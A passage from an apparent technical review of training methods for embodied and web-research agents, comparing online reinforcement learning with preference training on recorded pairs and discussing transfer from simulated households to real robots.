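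Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging VLMs and Embodied Intelligence with Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization*, alternate between reinforcement learning and supervised training. Their method, DPPO, doesn't use the DPO loss. The model first trains with GRPO on problems it sometimes solves, until its success rates level off. A stronger model then writes solutions to the problems the first model always fails, and supervised training on these solutions prepares the first model for the next round.

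Like DAgger, this method focuses the teacher's guidance on the student's failures, including problems that give GRPO no training signal. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model improved by 20.3 per cent over its starting point. The training rewards cover planning as well as skills such as counting, estimating distances and predicting what happens next, so the figure isn't a success rate for acting in an environment.

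### The case for recorded pairs

The cost of online training depends on the environment. A text simulator can run 128 attempts at once, but an agent that researches questions on the web may have to pay for every search. *OffSeeker* (2026) therefore trains research agents without online reinforcement learning. The supervised model makes several attempts at each task, and a strong language model scores them for consistency, accuracy and overall quality. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gives four pairs per task, or about 21,000 in all. Developers can reuse these pairs to try different settings without paying for the searches again.

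DPO also needs less memory because each update uses two answers to a prompt instead of a whole group. With a fixed dataset, the model cannot exploit a reward model during training. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online training on mathematics made the model's wording much less varied, and some runs collapsed into very short answers.

Training on recorded pairs can still be unstable. Agarwal and colleagues saw plain DPO collapse on fixed data, and ETO got worse when it returned to the same tasks for too many rounds. Keeping training stable therefore requires stopping early or adding a supervised term as IPR does.

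Safety is the strongest reason to use fixed comparisons. An online agent learns that an action is bad by taking it, which is acceptable in a simulated kitchen but not when the agent is handling a customer's payment or controlling a robot next to a person. PREFINE made simulated controllers safer without executing the alternative actions it compared with its recordings. The trained policy may still reach states that no recording covers, so someone has to supervise its first real attempts.

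For robot controllers, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weighs the efficiency of offline training against the robustness that PPO adds, and looks for a way to combine the two methods.

### From simulators to real homes and robots

GRAPE and DeformPAM avoided the problem of transfer by collecting their preference data on real robots. GRAPE's robot made 75 attempts. If each attempt took a minute, those would take an hour and a quarter, while the 32,000 attempts in an online ALFWorld run would take 22 days of continuous operation, not counting time spent resetting the scene. Training in a simulator avoids this delay, but the policy must then transfer to a real robot.

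Some evidence suggests that online training can help real robots. In *SRPO*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reward a vision-language-action model's failed attempts according to how much progress they made, measured against successful attempts from the same batch. They report better performance both in simulation and in the real world.

The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that such training might close the part of the gap that comes from grippers slipping and objects moving, since PPO's advantage was largest for disturbances of this kind. It may not close the part that comes from real camera images looking different from simulated ones, because PPO handled changes of appearance no better than supervised training did.

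Performance can drop sharply even when a model moves from one simulated scene to another. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the supervised model's success at finding hidden targets fell by more than two thirds in new scenes. VoTa-Bench showed no such drop, probably because its new rooms were no harder than the old ones.

The household results for D²PO, SPO, TCPO and MCTS-EP all come from simulators, where the task is easier than in a real home. In VoTa-Bench, an action works whenever its preconditions hold, and the planner's prompt records whether each earlier action succeeded. A real robot may drop an apple on the way to the fridge, and the planner would have to detect this from the camera image. The order of actions that D²PO learned should still apply in a real kitchen, but training pairs from a simulator where nothing slips contain no examples of noticing a dropped apple and going back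 for it.
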